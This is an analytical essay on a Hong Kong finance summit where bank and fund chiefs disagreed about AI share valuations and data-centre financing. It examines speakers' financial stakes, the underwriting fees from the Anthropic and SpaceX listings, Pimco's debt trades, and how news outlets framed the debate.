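On 22 October strategists at Pinto's own bank, JPMorgan, said that hedge funds and other investors had mostly closed their big bets on chip shares, which might limit further falls, according to 金融界. They also thought worries about AI financing were overdone. But on 30 October the Nasdaq index was down almost 3% at one point, and Intel fell by nearly 30%. Crowded bets were probably only part of the problem, with investors also lowering their estimates of profit. A less likely explanation is that more of these bets remained open than the strategists believed.

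Marks has avoided predicting a crash. *Is It a Bubble?* (Marks, 2025) discussed the widespread fear that America's biggest companies were propping up a bubble, and its follow-up, *AI Hurtles Ahead* (2026), recommended investing in AI moderately and selectively. In mid-October he said that AI was not yet a true bubble, because investors in a true bubble are oblivious to the risk, whereas everyone was talking about an AI bubble. Two weeks later he called setbacks healthy for the same reason.

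This is a psychological definition, so it doesn't contradict Connaughton, who saw a bubble in valuations. Its weakness is that people can worry about a bubble and stay invested, each hoping to sell before the others. 董 reports the veteran investor Jim Paulsen's view that giving up technology shares seems almost foolish even to people who are nervous about them, because the shares keep beating the market. Many investors could therefore be well aware of the danger and still crowd into the same shares.

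Investors who own an index fund are betting on AI, even if they never chose to. Solomon pointed out that ten companies supply 65% of the S&P 500's earnings growth (中新经纬). If total profits in the index rise by 10% in a year, those ten contribute 6.5 percentage points and the other 490 or so contribute 3.5. If the ten companies' profits merely stopped growing, the index's profit growth would drop to 3.5%.

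Market value is concentrated too. Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft made up about 21% of the index in October. In October 1999, it took nearly ten companies to reach that weight. If those three lost a quarter of their value, as in the example of the three-year delay, the index would fall by about 5% even if every other share price stayed the same.

The earnings growth may be partly temporary, because some of the ten buy from one another. Suppose a chipmaker spends $4 billion making chips and sells them to a hyperscaler for $10 billion. The chipmaker reports a $6 billion profit immediately, while the hyperscaler spreads its $10 billion cost over five years. Leaving aside what the chips earn, the two companies' combined profit is $4 billion higher in the first year and $2 billion lower in each of the next four. As long as purchases keep growing, the early profits outweigh the later costs. When purchases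 level off, the chipmaker's profits stop growing but the hyperscaler's annual costs keep rising for a time, which lowers the index's profits unless the chips are earning enough by then.

### Companies that grew into their prices

People who defend high valuations usually reply that some past companies, most famously Amazon, looked wildly expensive and turned out to be worth the price. Someone who put $1,000 into Amazon shares at their peak in December 1999 had less than $60 left by the autumn of 2001 and needed about ten years to break even. By the end of 2025, the investment was worth roughly $40,000.

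Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet, is an awkward precedent for the view that profits will justify AI companies' prices. At its peak in March 2000, the company was valued at about 200 times its yearly profit. The internet became as important as investors hoped, and Cisco's profit nearly quadrupled over the next 25 years, but its share price didn't return to its 2000 peak until December 2025. According to Morningstar, Marks calls episodes like this "inflection bubbles", which speed up progress while destroying investors' wealth.

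Both companies sold something customers wanted, and investors in 2000 would have struggled to say which deserved its price. Cramer argues that the comparison is unfair because investors in 2000 were bidding up hundreds of worthless companies. His argument applies to the weakest companies of that period but not to Cisco.

A better version of the reply is that investors don't have to pick the winner. Suppose ten AI developers are worth $100 billion each, and nine will fail. If the tenth is worth $1.61 trillion in five years, an investor who owns all ten will have earned 10% a year. High prices for companies that lose money can therefore be reasonable, even if most of them will fail. But this works only if the prices are low enough to make up for the failures. If each of the ten were worth $1 trillion today, they would have to be worth $16.1 trillion together in five years, and one winner on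 the scale of Amazon wouldn't be nearly enough.

### Share prices after the summit

Prices moved in the sceptics' direction on 5 November, two days after the main summit and the US midterm elections, when chip and AI shares fell sharply. The Nasdaq 100 fell 5.7%, from about 28,640 on 4 November to 27,003 on 6 November, and the S&P 500 fell 4.5%, according to index prices displayed with Duprey's and Thoelcke's articles. These prices were captured during the day, so the closing prices differ a little. Even after a small recovery before trading opened on 6 November, Nvidia's shares were down by about a fifth in a month and up only 1.8% since the start of the year.

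Eric Weiner, an editor at Bloomberg, attributed the fall to politics, a cause none of the five had named. He said that data centre companies had given their money to Republicans, and that the states Democrats had just won could now refuse to allow data centres. If permits become harder to get, AI companies may earn their profits later, which would lower their share prices, as Pinto's argument implies. But companies with finished data centres could charge more because data centre capacity would be scarcer.

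Falling share prices at the largest companies also made the rest of the market look better. Liz Ann Sonders of the broker Charles Schwab said that about 75% of the companies in the S&P 500 had beaten the index over the past month, up from 17% a few weeks earlier. Some had beaten it only by falling less. Pick had already said that most shares were well below their highs.

Warnings like those from Hong Kong have been poor guides to when prices will fall. At the 2025 summit, Solomon and Pick both said a large fall in share prices was possible (Bloomberg's *Global Financiers Fret Over US Insurers, Immigration Curbs*), but the Nasdaq 100 set a new record in October 2026. Neither banker gave a date, so the record doesn't make their warnings wrong, but an investor who sold everything in response would have missed the rise.

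A month of share prices can't settle the argument. An index that typically rises or falls by 20% in a year typically moves by about 6% in a month for no lasting reason. The original buyer in Pinto's case earns 6% a year instead of 10%, a shortfall of only about a third of a percentage point a month. It would take about a century of returns to tell a 6% return from a 10% return with reasonable confidence. The loss may instead come all at once, as a sudden fall of 25%, but such a fall wouldn't settle the argument by itself either. The shares that Aschenbrenner's fund had to sell in July also fell steeply, and they recovered much of the loss within days.

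## Who took which side, and what each stood to gain

A simple explanation of the disagreement is that banks were optimistic because they earn fees on deals, and investors were worried because they bear any later losses. The table lists the ten speakers' views and what their firms are known to have at stake.

| Speaker | Business | View of the technology | View of prices or financing | Known stake in AI |
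|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon, Goldman Sachs | Investment bank | A supercycle that will raise productivity | Good companies will find capital; some investors will lose money | Fees of about $113 million from Anthropic's listing and $100 million from SpaceX's |
| Pick, Morgan Stanley | Investment bank | Biggest advance since the internet | Spending will continue; it may crowd out other borrowers | Similar fees, and a role in the loans for Anthropic's chips |
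| Pinto, JPMorgan | Bank | Bullish | Shares assume growth that is too steep; a correction is possible | About $55 million from Anthropic's listing |
| Gray, Blackstone | Private equity, property and credit | Demand far exceeds supply | Some scepticism is healthy; investment will keep growing | Data centres, loans for Anthropic's chips, a consulting company |
| Zhao, Citadel Securities | Market maker | Nobody can know its revenue | Shares are hard to value, so prices swing | Earns from trading, whether prices rise or fall |
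| Roman, Pimco | Asset manager, mainly bonds | Not reported | Financing may become excessive; current deals are attractive | Billions of dollars of data centre debt |
| Connaughton, Bain Capital | Private equity | Not reported | There is a bubble that may burst | Not reported |
| Johnson, Franklin Templeton | Asset manager | Its development is uncertain | Investment may have gone too far | Recommends technology companies' short-term debt |
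| Jonsson, Capital Group | Asset manager | Adoption is slower than AI companies expect | Profits may disappoint | Not reported |
| Marks, Oaktree | Asset manager, mainly corporate debt | Very hard to forecast | A crowded trade, but no reason to stay out entirely | Not reported |

The people in the table disagreed about prices and financing, though none of them thought the technology would fail. The simple explanation fits their disagreement fairly well. Two of the three bankers were mainly optimistic, and five of the six investors were mainly worried. These counts exclude Zhao, whose firm is neither an investment bank nor an asset manager.

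But nine people are too few to establish a pattern. Even if profession made no difference, two or more of the three bankers would be among the three optimists 23% of the time (in 19 of the 84 ways to pick three people from nine). Reporters also picked these speakers from about 280 guests and had reason to favor people who disagreed, because disagreement makes a better story.

### What the banks earned

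In June, Anthropic chose Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its listing, with JPMorgan also involved, according to PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (2026). When Solomon and Pick spoke in Hong Kong, their banks were therefore about to sell an AI company's shares to investors much like those in the audience. The shares began trading 16 days later, on 19 November.

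Anthropic and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion in total. The 22 banks that underwrote the sale kept about 56 cents a share, or 0.68% of the price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026). Their fees totaled roughly $550 million. Chittum (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece*, puts JPMorgan's portion at about $55 million.

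SpaceX's share sale in June had already earned the banks $500 million, including roughly $100 million each for Goldman and Morgan Stanley. The banks earned commission on the first $75 billion of shares. Strong demand then let them sell extra shares without commission, which brought the sale to $86.2 billion.

Someone who bought $1 million of Anthropic shares in the listing will lose $500,000 if the price halves. The banks earned about $6,800 for selling those shares and will keep that fee whatever happens to the price. This is the best argument for discounting a banker's optimism. On the first day of trading, though, the shares rose 17%, a gain of nearly $14 billion for the buyers and 25 times the banks' fees.

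Underwriters also take some risk. Goldman and Morgan Stanley each committed to buy 200.9 million Anthropic shares, worth $16.7 billion. If one of them had failed to resell any of its shares and the price had fallen by 10%, it would have lost almost 15 times its fee. Such a loss is unlikely, because banks collect orders before they commit. They run a greater risk with loans. Some lenders struggled to sell the loans they had made for data centres linked to Oracle, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026).

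The fee from a single listing is small for banks of this size. Morgan Stanley's share traders brought in $4.12 billion in the third quarter of 2025, Bloomberg reported. The banks gain more from a busy market. Before Anthropic's sale, Goldman, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had each earned more than $330 million from US listings in 2026, compared with about $260 million in 2025. A long fall in share prices would probably stop many companies from listing, though it might help the trading desks for a while because investors trade more when prices are volatile.

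Bankers acknowledge this interest openly. In October, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America said AI investment was important for the bank's debt businesses, according to Reuters' *As Wall Street banks finance and adopt AI, risks mount* (2026). That week Solomon told analysts that "no one knows how the demands for capital and compute will evolve", and that Goldman therefore had to be careful about what it financed. In Hong Kong, he spoke more confidently about both demand and capital. The change in audience may partly explain the change in tone, since analysts want to know whether Goldman is taking too much risk, while many of the summit's guests were potential customers.

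### Speakers who don't fit

Pinto, JPMorgan's vice chairman, is the clearest exception. He said that AI shares could suffer a correction when his bank was about to help take one of the largest AI companies public. He also thought that other companies with high AI-linked valuations could come under pressure as investors lowered their expectations, AsiaOne reported.

Pick is a less clear exception. He said that 85% of S&P 500 shares were at least 10% below their highs, meaning that part of the adjustment was over, which is a reason to buy, even though the remark sounds like a warning. His warning about crowding out is harder to explain by Morgan Stanley's interest in AI deals, but the bank also arranges borrowing for companies outside AI, which crowding out would hurt.

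Solomon acknowledged that investors who buy what banks sell "will find situations where they pick wrong, where they lose money." According to 中新经纬, he also agreed with Pick about the risks to the market and said that risk managers must always watch for unlikely but severe losses.

Gray, the one optimistic investor, has a great deal to lose if he is wrong, unlike an underwriter who collects a fee and moves on. Blackstone owns data centres and has promised some of the riskier loans for Anthropic's chips. But Blackstone also benefits when people believe in the boom, because that makes it easier to find the tenants, lenders and eventual buyers its data centres need.

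Gray and Roman shared a session in Hong Kong, and their firms had already dealt with each other over an Oracle data centre campus in Michigan. Blackstone was one of the project's backers and Pimco was its largest lender, so one faced an owner's risks and the other a lender's. Lenders pay most attention to what could go wrong because they don't share in the owner's gains. If a data centre costs $10 billion and the owner borrows $8 billion of that, a rise in its value to $14 billion turns the owner's $2 billion into $6 billion, while the lender still gets back only $8 billion plus interest. If the value falls to $7 billion and the owner stops paying, the lender loses $1 billion.

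This explains the contrast between Gray and Roman better than a division between banks and investors does. But it doesn't explain why Connaughton saw a bubble, since his firm mostly owns companies, as Blackstone's private equity funds do.

Asset managers also have a reason to reassure clients who own AI shares, because they usually charge a percentage of the money they manage. A firm that charges 0.5% on $100 billion earns $500 million a year, and if prices fall by 20% it earns $400 million. Yet Johnson and Jonsson gave warnings. They may have been protecting their reputations, since clients are more forgiving of a loss they were told to expect. But if a speaker's interests can explain both reassurance and warnings, they can explain almost anything the speaker says.

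### Pimco's trading

Pimco was one of the largest buyers of AI debt long before its chief executive warned that there might be too much of it. In October 2025 it led a $27 billion debt financing for Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana and bought about $18 billion of it. The price of the debt rose from 100 cents on the dollar to more than 110 within about a week. By then Pimco had a paper profit of roughly $2 billion and had sold more than $1 billion of the debt, according to The Real Deal's *Pimco rakes in $2B windfall on Meta’s data center debt* (2025).

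Pimco then put about $10 billion into the Michigan campus. Bank of America, which arranged the deal, and Blackstone's partner Related Digital at first wanted shorter-term debt because it would cost less. Pimco insisted on bonds that would last as long as Oracle's lease. In the Meta deal, Pimco obtained a promise that Meta would reimburse investors for some of their losses if Meta left the data centre early and the building had lost too much value.

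These terms protect Pimco from some of the dangers Roman described in Hong Kong, such as a borrower having to replace its debt during a crisis. Roman could consistently believe that Pimco's own deals were safe and many others were not. Earlier in 2026 he called the Meta debt "incredibly attractive", while Dan Ivascyn, Pimco's chief investment officer, said AI was "not a sector where we want to be overweight".

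By October 2026, Pimco had sold about half of its holdings in both projects, according to 杨's *报道：AI融资弄潮儿Pimco见好就收，砍半Meta和甲骨文债券仓位，躲过大跌*. The article relies on a Bloomberg report that cites regulatory filings and unnamed people. Those people said Pimco had bought the debt for clearly less than the official price. It sold about $3 billion of the Meta debt within eight months, for more than 100 cents on the dollar.

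Pimco also stayed out of several later deals, including about $11 billion of junk bonds from the Japanese investor SoftBank, Broadcom's financing for Anthropic, and a loan for an Oracle-linked data centre in New Mexico. But it bought $4 billion of a SpaceX financing, so it was still willing to fund some AI deals.

金融界, also citing people familiar with the matter, reports that Pimco used interest-rate hedges. These hedges pay out when interest rates rise, offsetting the resulting fall in bond prices. They do not protect Pimco if investors lose confidence in Oracle itself.

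According to both accounts, Pimco sold before the worst of the fall. That seems right, but the timing of its Oracle sales is uncertain. In late July, Bloomberg reported that Pimco held about $10 billion of the Oracle debt, which had by then fallen to about 95 cents on the dollar. Unless that figure was only the original purchase, Pimco made most of its Oracle sales after the decline had begun, though perhaps before the price reached 88 cents in October. It also remained one of the largest holders. If it kept $5 billion of the bonds, the fall from their issue price of 98.7 cents to 88 cents would have cost it $535 million, less the initial discount it received.

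The trades make Roman's warning more believable, because a firm that expected no trouble would have had less reason to sell half of two profitable investments and refuse several new ones. But the warning could also benefit Pimco, since nervous competitors would leave it more room to demand good terms on the next deal. It could also hurt Pimco by lowering the price of the debt it still owned.

金融界 reports that Pimco strategist Lotfi Karoui took a calmer view two weeks after the summit. Bonds backed by data centres that hyperscalers rent yielded 146 basis points more than the same hyperscalers' own bonds, down from almost 180 in late September. Karoui expected the gap to narrow further because permits and rising costs were delaying construction, so fewer new bonds would be issued. He thought the build-out would take longer but not be much smaller.

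The two views are compatible, since delays would spread the borrowing that worried Roman over more years. But it is easy to find a motive for either view. If the gap narrowed by another 34 basis points, a ten-year bond would gain about 2.5% in value, so Pimco would profit from Karoui's optimism as an owner of these bonds and from Roman's pessimism as a buyer of new ones.

### What a motive can tell us

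AI companies' future profits depend on customers, costs and competitors, so the way Goldman Sachs earns its fees can't make Solomon's forecast wrong. It can only affect how much an outsider learns from hearing him make that forecast.

For example, an observer might start out thinking the boom is equally likely to be sound or unsound. A banker with fees at stake might express optimism 90% of the time if the boom is sound and 80% of the time if it isn't. Hearing that optimism should raise the observer's confidence that the boom is sound from 50% to 53%. Hearing a warning from the same banker should lower it to 33%, because the banker would warn twice as often if the boom were unsound. These percentages are invented, but they show why Pinto's warning is stronger evidence than another bank chief's confidence would be, and why biased optimism is still weak evidence for the boom rather than evidence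 against it.

A speaker's motive matters less when others can check the claim. Gray's twenty-fold figure, for example, could be checked against the accounts of the companies in Blackstone's funds. His stake in the answer is still a reason to ask what he left out, such as the starting amount.

Stakes can also result from beliefs. Blackstone presumably bought data centres because its managers already expected demand for computing power to grow, so Gray's optimism may be as much a cause of the investment as a result of it. Speakers' businesses can also give them knowledge as well as a motive. Solomon hears from companies that want to raise money, and Roman sees the terms they are willing to accept. An expert with no stake in AI would be easier to trust but might know much less.

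### What changed after the 2025 summit

Bankers' profession alone doesn't explain their optimism, because Solomon and Pick warned in November 2025 of a possible large fall in share prices. Pick said investors should welcome falls of 10–15% that didn't come from a serious economic shock, and called this "a healthy development". The two were still positive about other subjects, including the flow of deals and China's recovery.

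Some of the doubts about AI itself also came from a banker, Georges Elhedery, who runs HSBC. He said that consumers weren't yet willing to pay for AI and that companies were cautious because they hadn't seen large gains in productivity. He expected the revenue to arrive "probably later than the expectations of investors", Asianet Newsable reported. William Ford, an investor at General Atlantic, agreed, calling the productivity payoff "a 10-, 20-year play". Jonsson, who works for an asset manager, made a very similar complaint to Elhedery's in 2026.

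A month later, at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Sergio Ermotti of the Swiss bank UBS asked when AI investments would begin to produce cash. Oliver Bäte, who runs Pimco's parent company, Allianz, shared the concern, according to The Asset (2025).

The biggest change by November 2026 was in prices. When Pick said in 2025 that a fall would be healthy, the Nasdaq index had risen 30.7% since the start of the year. When he spoke in 2026, the Nasdaq 100 had just dropped more than 10%. He could sound more reassuring without having changed his mind, because the market had already had the kind of fall he meant.

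The banks also had more to gain from AI. Companies worldwide raised more than $357 billion through listings in 2026, up from $186 billion in 2025, and Anthropic and SpaceX accounted for nearly half of the 2026 total. Including the Anthropic fee, Goldman and Morgan Stanley each earned at least $440 million from US listings, about 70% more than the year before.

The worries had broadened. In 2025 Elhedery and Ford mainly asked when customers would pay. A year later some of the largest technology companies were spending more cash than they collected, so Roman could also ask who would lend them the difference. AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026) describes a similar change at two October conferences, where investors and officials who had once worried mostly about high valuations were also discussing whether AI systems might escape human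 control.

Lower share prices and higher fees would both make Solomon and Pick more reassuring than they were in 2025. Because both changes came in the same year, it's unclear which did more to alter the bankers' tone. Their views would be more informative when shares are expensive again and few AI companies are preparing to list.

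## How news organisations described the disagreement

Bloomberg reported the summit as a dispute between the heads of Wall Street banks and the managers of large investment funds. InternetUA's *Волатильність проти перспектив* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, links to the Bloomberg article. The link's wording suggests that the headline was "Wall Street CEOs, Big Global Money Managers Debate AI Risks", although editors sometimes change a headline without changing the URL. Several other news organisations covered the same day without dividing the speakers by profession.

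### Headlines and openings

AsiaOne and the English edition of the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat ran the same Reuters report under the same headline. The table lists paraphrased headlines and opening claims from five reports from 3 November.

| Outlet | Headline | Opening claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Bank chiefs and big money managers debate AI risks | Banks stress AI's future profits, while investors warn of a bubble (as InternetUA relays it) |
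| Reuters | Big technology deals must keep pace with the AI boom, but risks remain high | Technology companies need more capital, and the industry may suffer a correction |
| Caixin | A Wall Street asset manager warns that AI financing may become excessive | Speakers differed on whether AI spending would cause financial trouble |
| Financial News, South Korea | Wall Street chiefs count on earnings and AI demand, and look to Asia | Finance chiefs liked earnings and AI demand but were wary of uncertainty |
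| 金融界 | Wall Street giants argue fiercely over an AI bubble | Asset managers worry about financing and prices, while investment banks remain optimistic |

Reuters attributed both of its opening claims to "global financial leaders", although Gray talked about the need for capital and Pinto about a possible correction in AI shares. Someone who read only the opening would not learn that the speakers disagreed.

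Caixin mentioned a disagreement in its opening but named only one speaker there, Roman, whose warning it also used in the headline. Financial News was more positive in its headline than in its first sentence, which balanced optimism with caution. It then turned to investment opportunities in South Korea and the rest of Asia, which Scott Nuttall, co-chief executive of the private equity firm KKR, discussed at the summit.

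The word "debate" is a little strong. Roman and Gray shared a stage, but Solomon and Pick spoke in a different session, and none of these reports describes them answering the fund managers. 金融界 went further than Bloomberg and called the argument fierce.

### Two reports of the same speakers

Reuters quoted or paraphrased six of the ten executives and 金融界 covered eight, with only four appearing in both reports. Reuters left out Connaughton, Johnson, Jonsson and Marks, all investors who gave warnings. 金融界 left out Pinto and Zhao, who are hard to classify if the disagreement is described as one between optimistic banks and worried asset managers.

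| Speaker | In Reuters' report | In 金融界's report |
|---|---|---|
| Solomon | Good companies can raise money, but some investors will lose theirs | AI is driving a technology supercycle, though not a smooth one |
| Pick | US markets show early signs of nearing a correction | AI spending may reach $10–15 trillion but could crowd out other borrowers |
| Gray | Demand is far ahead of supply, but costly capital and scepticism will slow the pace | Some scepticism is healthy, but underestimating AI is also a risk |
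| Roman | AI financing deals are attractive, and Pimco will do more | AI financing may grow beyond what markets can reasonably supply |

Reuters presents Pick only as giving a warning and Roman only as confident, whereas 金融界 presents Pick as mainly optimistic and Roman as worried. Both reports appear to be accurate, but the two outlets chose different remarks by the same two people.

The choice and labelling of speakers also affect how strongly profession seems to predict opinion. 金融界 includes three optimists, all under a heading about investment banks, and five worried asset managers. If profession made no difference, the three people under the banking heading would be the three optimists in only one of 56 possible arrangements, or about 2% of the time. But Gray, one of the three, is an investor. With him counted correctly, both remaining bankers would be optimists 11% of the time by chance.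 金融界 also leaves out Pinto, a banker who expected a possible correction. When he is added, making nine bankers and investors in all, at least two of the three bankers would be optimists 23% of the time by chance, so the pattern is weak.

Someone who read only Reuters' report might reasonably get almost the opposite impression, that bankers were the cautious ones. The two investors in it, Gray and Roman, both sound positive about AI deals, and the clearest warning about AI shares comes from Pinto, vice chairman of a bank.

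### Roman's warning

The first short reports of Roman's remarks already differed on what the $10 trillion was. 新浪财经 described it at 10:10 as debt alone, while 钛媒体 described it two hours later as financing in general.

The reports also differ on when financing would become excessive. 钛媒体's headline combines the forecast with the warning, so that financing becomes excessive when it reaches $10 trillion. 新浪财经 and Caixin report Roman as saying that it becomes excessive at some point, which he does not specify. At $2 trillion a year, financing would take five years to reach $10 trillion, but only two to reach a limit of, say, $4 trillion. An investor who took $10 trillion as the danger level could therefore feel safe for much too long. The vaguer wording is probably closer to what Roman said, since Caixin prints some of his English words beside its translation.

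Reuters mentioned Roman only in its last sentence, which reported that he found AI financing deals attractive. A bond investor who relied on Reuters might conclude that Pimco, one of the biggest buyers of AI debt, wanted more of it, while one who relied on Caixin might conclude that Pimco was preparing for trouble. Roman's position included both views, and both are consistent with the trading 杨 described in October, when Pimco sold some AI debt and bought more.

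### Xiao's speech

Xiao Yuanqi, the Chinese financial regulator, received even more varied treatment. Four outlets drew different headlines from one speech.

| Hong Kong time | Outlet | Subject of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 10:26 | 财联社 | Technological revolutions produce bubbles but also greater long-term growth |
| 13:59 | Reuters, in AsiaOne | AI investment is becoming too concentrated |
| 16:24 | Caixin | Too much money for AI may crowd out traditional industries |
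| 23:26 | 李, in National Business Daily | The market can absorb AI bubbles in the long run, but concentrated funding squeezes traditional industries |

财联社 reported three sentences about bubbles and nothing on concentration. Reuters covered concentration and crowding out, including Xiao's remark that the influx of capital was "potentially fueling excessively rapid expansion", but did not mention bubbles. A reader of 财联社 would learn that a senior regulator was fairly relaxed about an AI bubble, while a reader of Reuters would learn that he was alarmed by AI investment.

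Nationality alone does not explain the difference. Caixin and 财联社 are both Chinese, but Caixin's headline is closer to Reuters', which reported the danger, than to 财联社's, which was reassuring.

According to 李, Xiao discussed bubbles first, then growth, inflation and jobs. 李's account ends with the warning about concentration. Unlike the two short reports, it also explains why Xiao expected AI to have a roughly neutral effect on inflation: heavy investment in AI would push prices up, while weaker investment elsewhere would hold them down. Crowding out, which is bad for traditional companies, might therefore also limit inflation.

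Outlets differ even in how they word the same sentence. 财联社 reports that Xiao expected the economy to absorb a bubble and produce greater growth, but 李 quotes him as saying it would produce greater value. The two Chinese words differ by one character. The difference matters little here, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of a quotation in a news flash.

Neither Reuters' general report nor 金融界's mentions Xiao, a regulator, although he spoke about the same subject at the same summit. The reports were about banks and asset managers, which may explain why they left him out.

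### Retellings of Bloomberg's account

金融界 credits its article to Jin10, a Chinese financial news service, and doesn't mention Bloomberg. But it divides the disagreement into the same two sides as Bloomberg's account, and shares several details with InternetUA's summary of that account, including the crowded trade, the Nasdaq 100's correction and the estimate of $10–15 trillion. Jin10 probably drew on Bloomberg, directly or through another retelling. InternetUA took its text from another Ukrainian site, mind.ua, so it is at least two steps removed from Bloomberg's original.

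The two retellings treat the speakers' qualifications very differently.

| Point | 金融界 | InternetUA |
|---|---|---|
| AI borrowing may crowd out other companies | Included, as Pick's view | Not included |
| The bubble may burst | Included, as Connaughton's view | Becomes an inevitable fall |
| Growth will be uneven | Included, as Solomon's view | Becomes a claim that volatility is temporary |
| Interest rates, war or a eurozone crisis could cause trouble | Included, as Roman's view | Becomes a general sensitivity to economic shocks |
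| Goldman and Morgan Stanley have leading roles in Anthropic's listing | Included | Not included |
| Both sides consider AI fundamentally important | Not stated | Included |

InternetUA names none of the speakers, which is probably its most serious omission. It attributes Pick's estimate to investment bankers in general, although nobody else in these reports gives that figure. It presents Connaughton's remark about a bubble as a warning from investors in general, although 董 reported Marks saying in October that AI was not yet a true bubble. Without names, readers can't look up a speaker's other remarks or ask what the speaker's firm stands to gain.

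InternetUA also describes the bankers as emphasising colossal profits from AI. The $10–15 trillion it then mentions is capital expenditure, which the companies have to pay before they earn anything. Pick did expect AI to raise productivity, but nobody at the summit forecast profits on that scale. A reader who mistook the spending for profit would think the optimists had answered the main question about AI shares, when they had mostly estimated how much the companies would spend.

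However, InternetUA's shorter retelling is better in one respect, because it reports that both sides considered AI important, which makes clear that they were arguing about prices and financing. Readers of 金融界 have to infer this from the individual remarks.

Mistakes can also enter when one outlet rewrites another's report. 杨's article on Pimco, which also relies on Bloomberg, puts the financing of Meta's Louisiana data centre at about $18 billion and dates it to 2024. The Real Deal reported that $18 billion was only Pimco's share and that the deal took place in 2025. AsiaOne and Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted Reuters' report of the summit instead of rewriting it, which made such mistakes less likely.

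### Strengths and weaknesses of the two-sided account

Bloomberg's framing has the advantage of directing attention to how each speaker's firm makes money. 金融界 described the argument, then the banks' roles in the Anthropic and SpaceX listings and Pimco's sales of AI debt. Reuters identified Blackstone as an investor in AI infrastructure and Morgan Stanley as a lender for Anthropic's chips. It didn't mention that Goldman and Morgan Stanley were about to sell Anthropic's shares, which readers need to know when deciding how far to trust Solomon.

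The framing also shows a real disagreement between Solomon and Roman about whether investors will supply enough money. Reuters' opening treats the speakers as a single group, which obscures this disagreement.

Describing the disagreement as two-sided merges separate worries about financing, valuations and adoption into one. It puts Pick and Gray on the same side, although Pick's concern about crowding out is closer to Roman's worry than to anything Gray said.

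The account also obscures differences in timescale. InternetUA's headline contrasts volatility with prospects, but a share can have both. If it falls by 30% next year and then rises by about 11% a year for ten years, it will be worth twice today's price. An investor who warned about the fall and a banker who promised the long rise would both be right.

金融界 presented Marks differently on consecutive days. On 2 November it published an article from the financial site 格隆汇 under a headline in which Marks called market volatility healthy and said AI was still at an early stage, which is very like Pick's comparison with the second inning of a baseball game. The next day it listed Marks among the asset managers giving warnings, because he had called AI a crowded trade. Marks could easily hold all these views, but a report that puts everyone on one of two sides has to emphasise only some of them.

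The sides can also change from year to year. Bloomberg began its report on the 2025 summit with warnings from "the world's top bankers and investors", including Solomon and Pick. Other outlets gave the two bankers' remarks more prominence. In *Goldman Sachs' and Morgan Stanley's CEOs said what?* (2025), the financial writer Sam Ro said that almost every financial news site had "essentially the same alarming headline" the next morning. A year later, Bloomberg put the same two bankers on the optimistic side.
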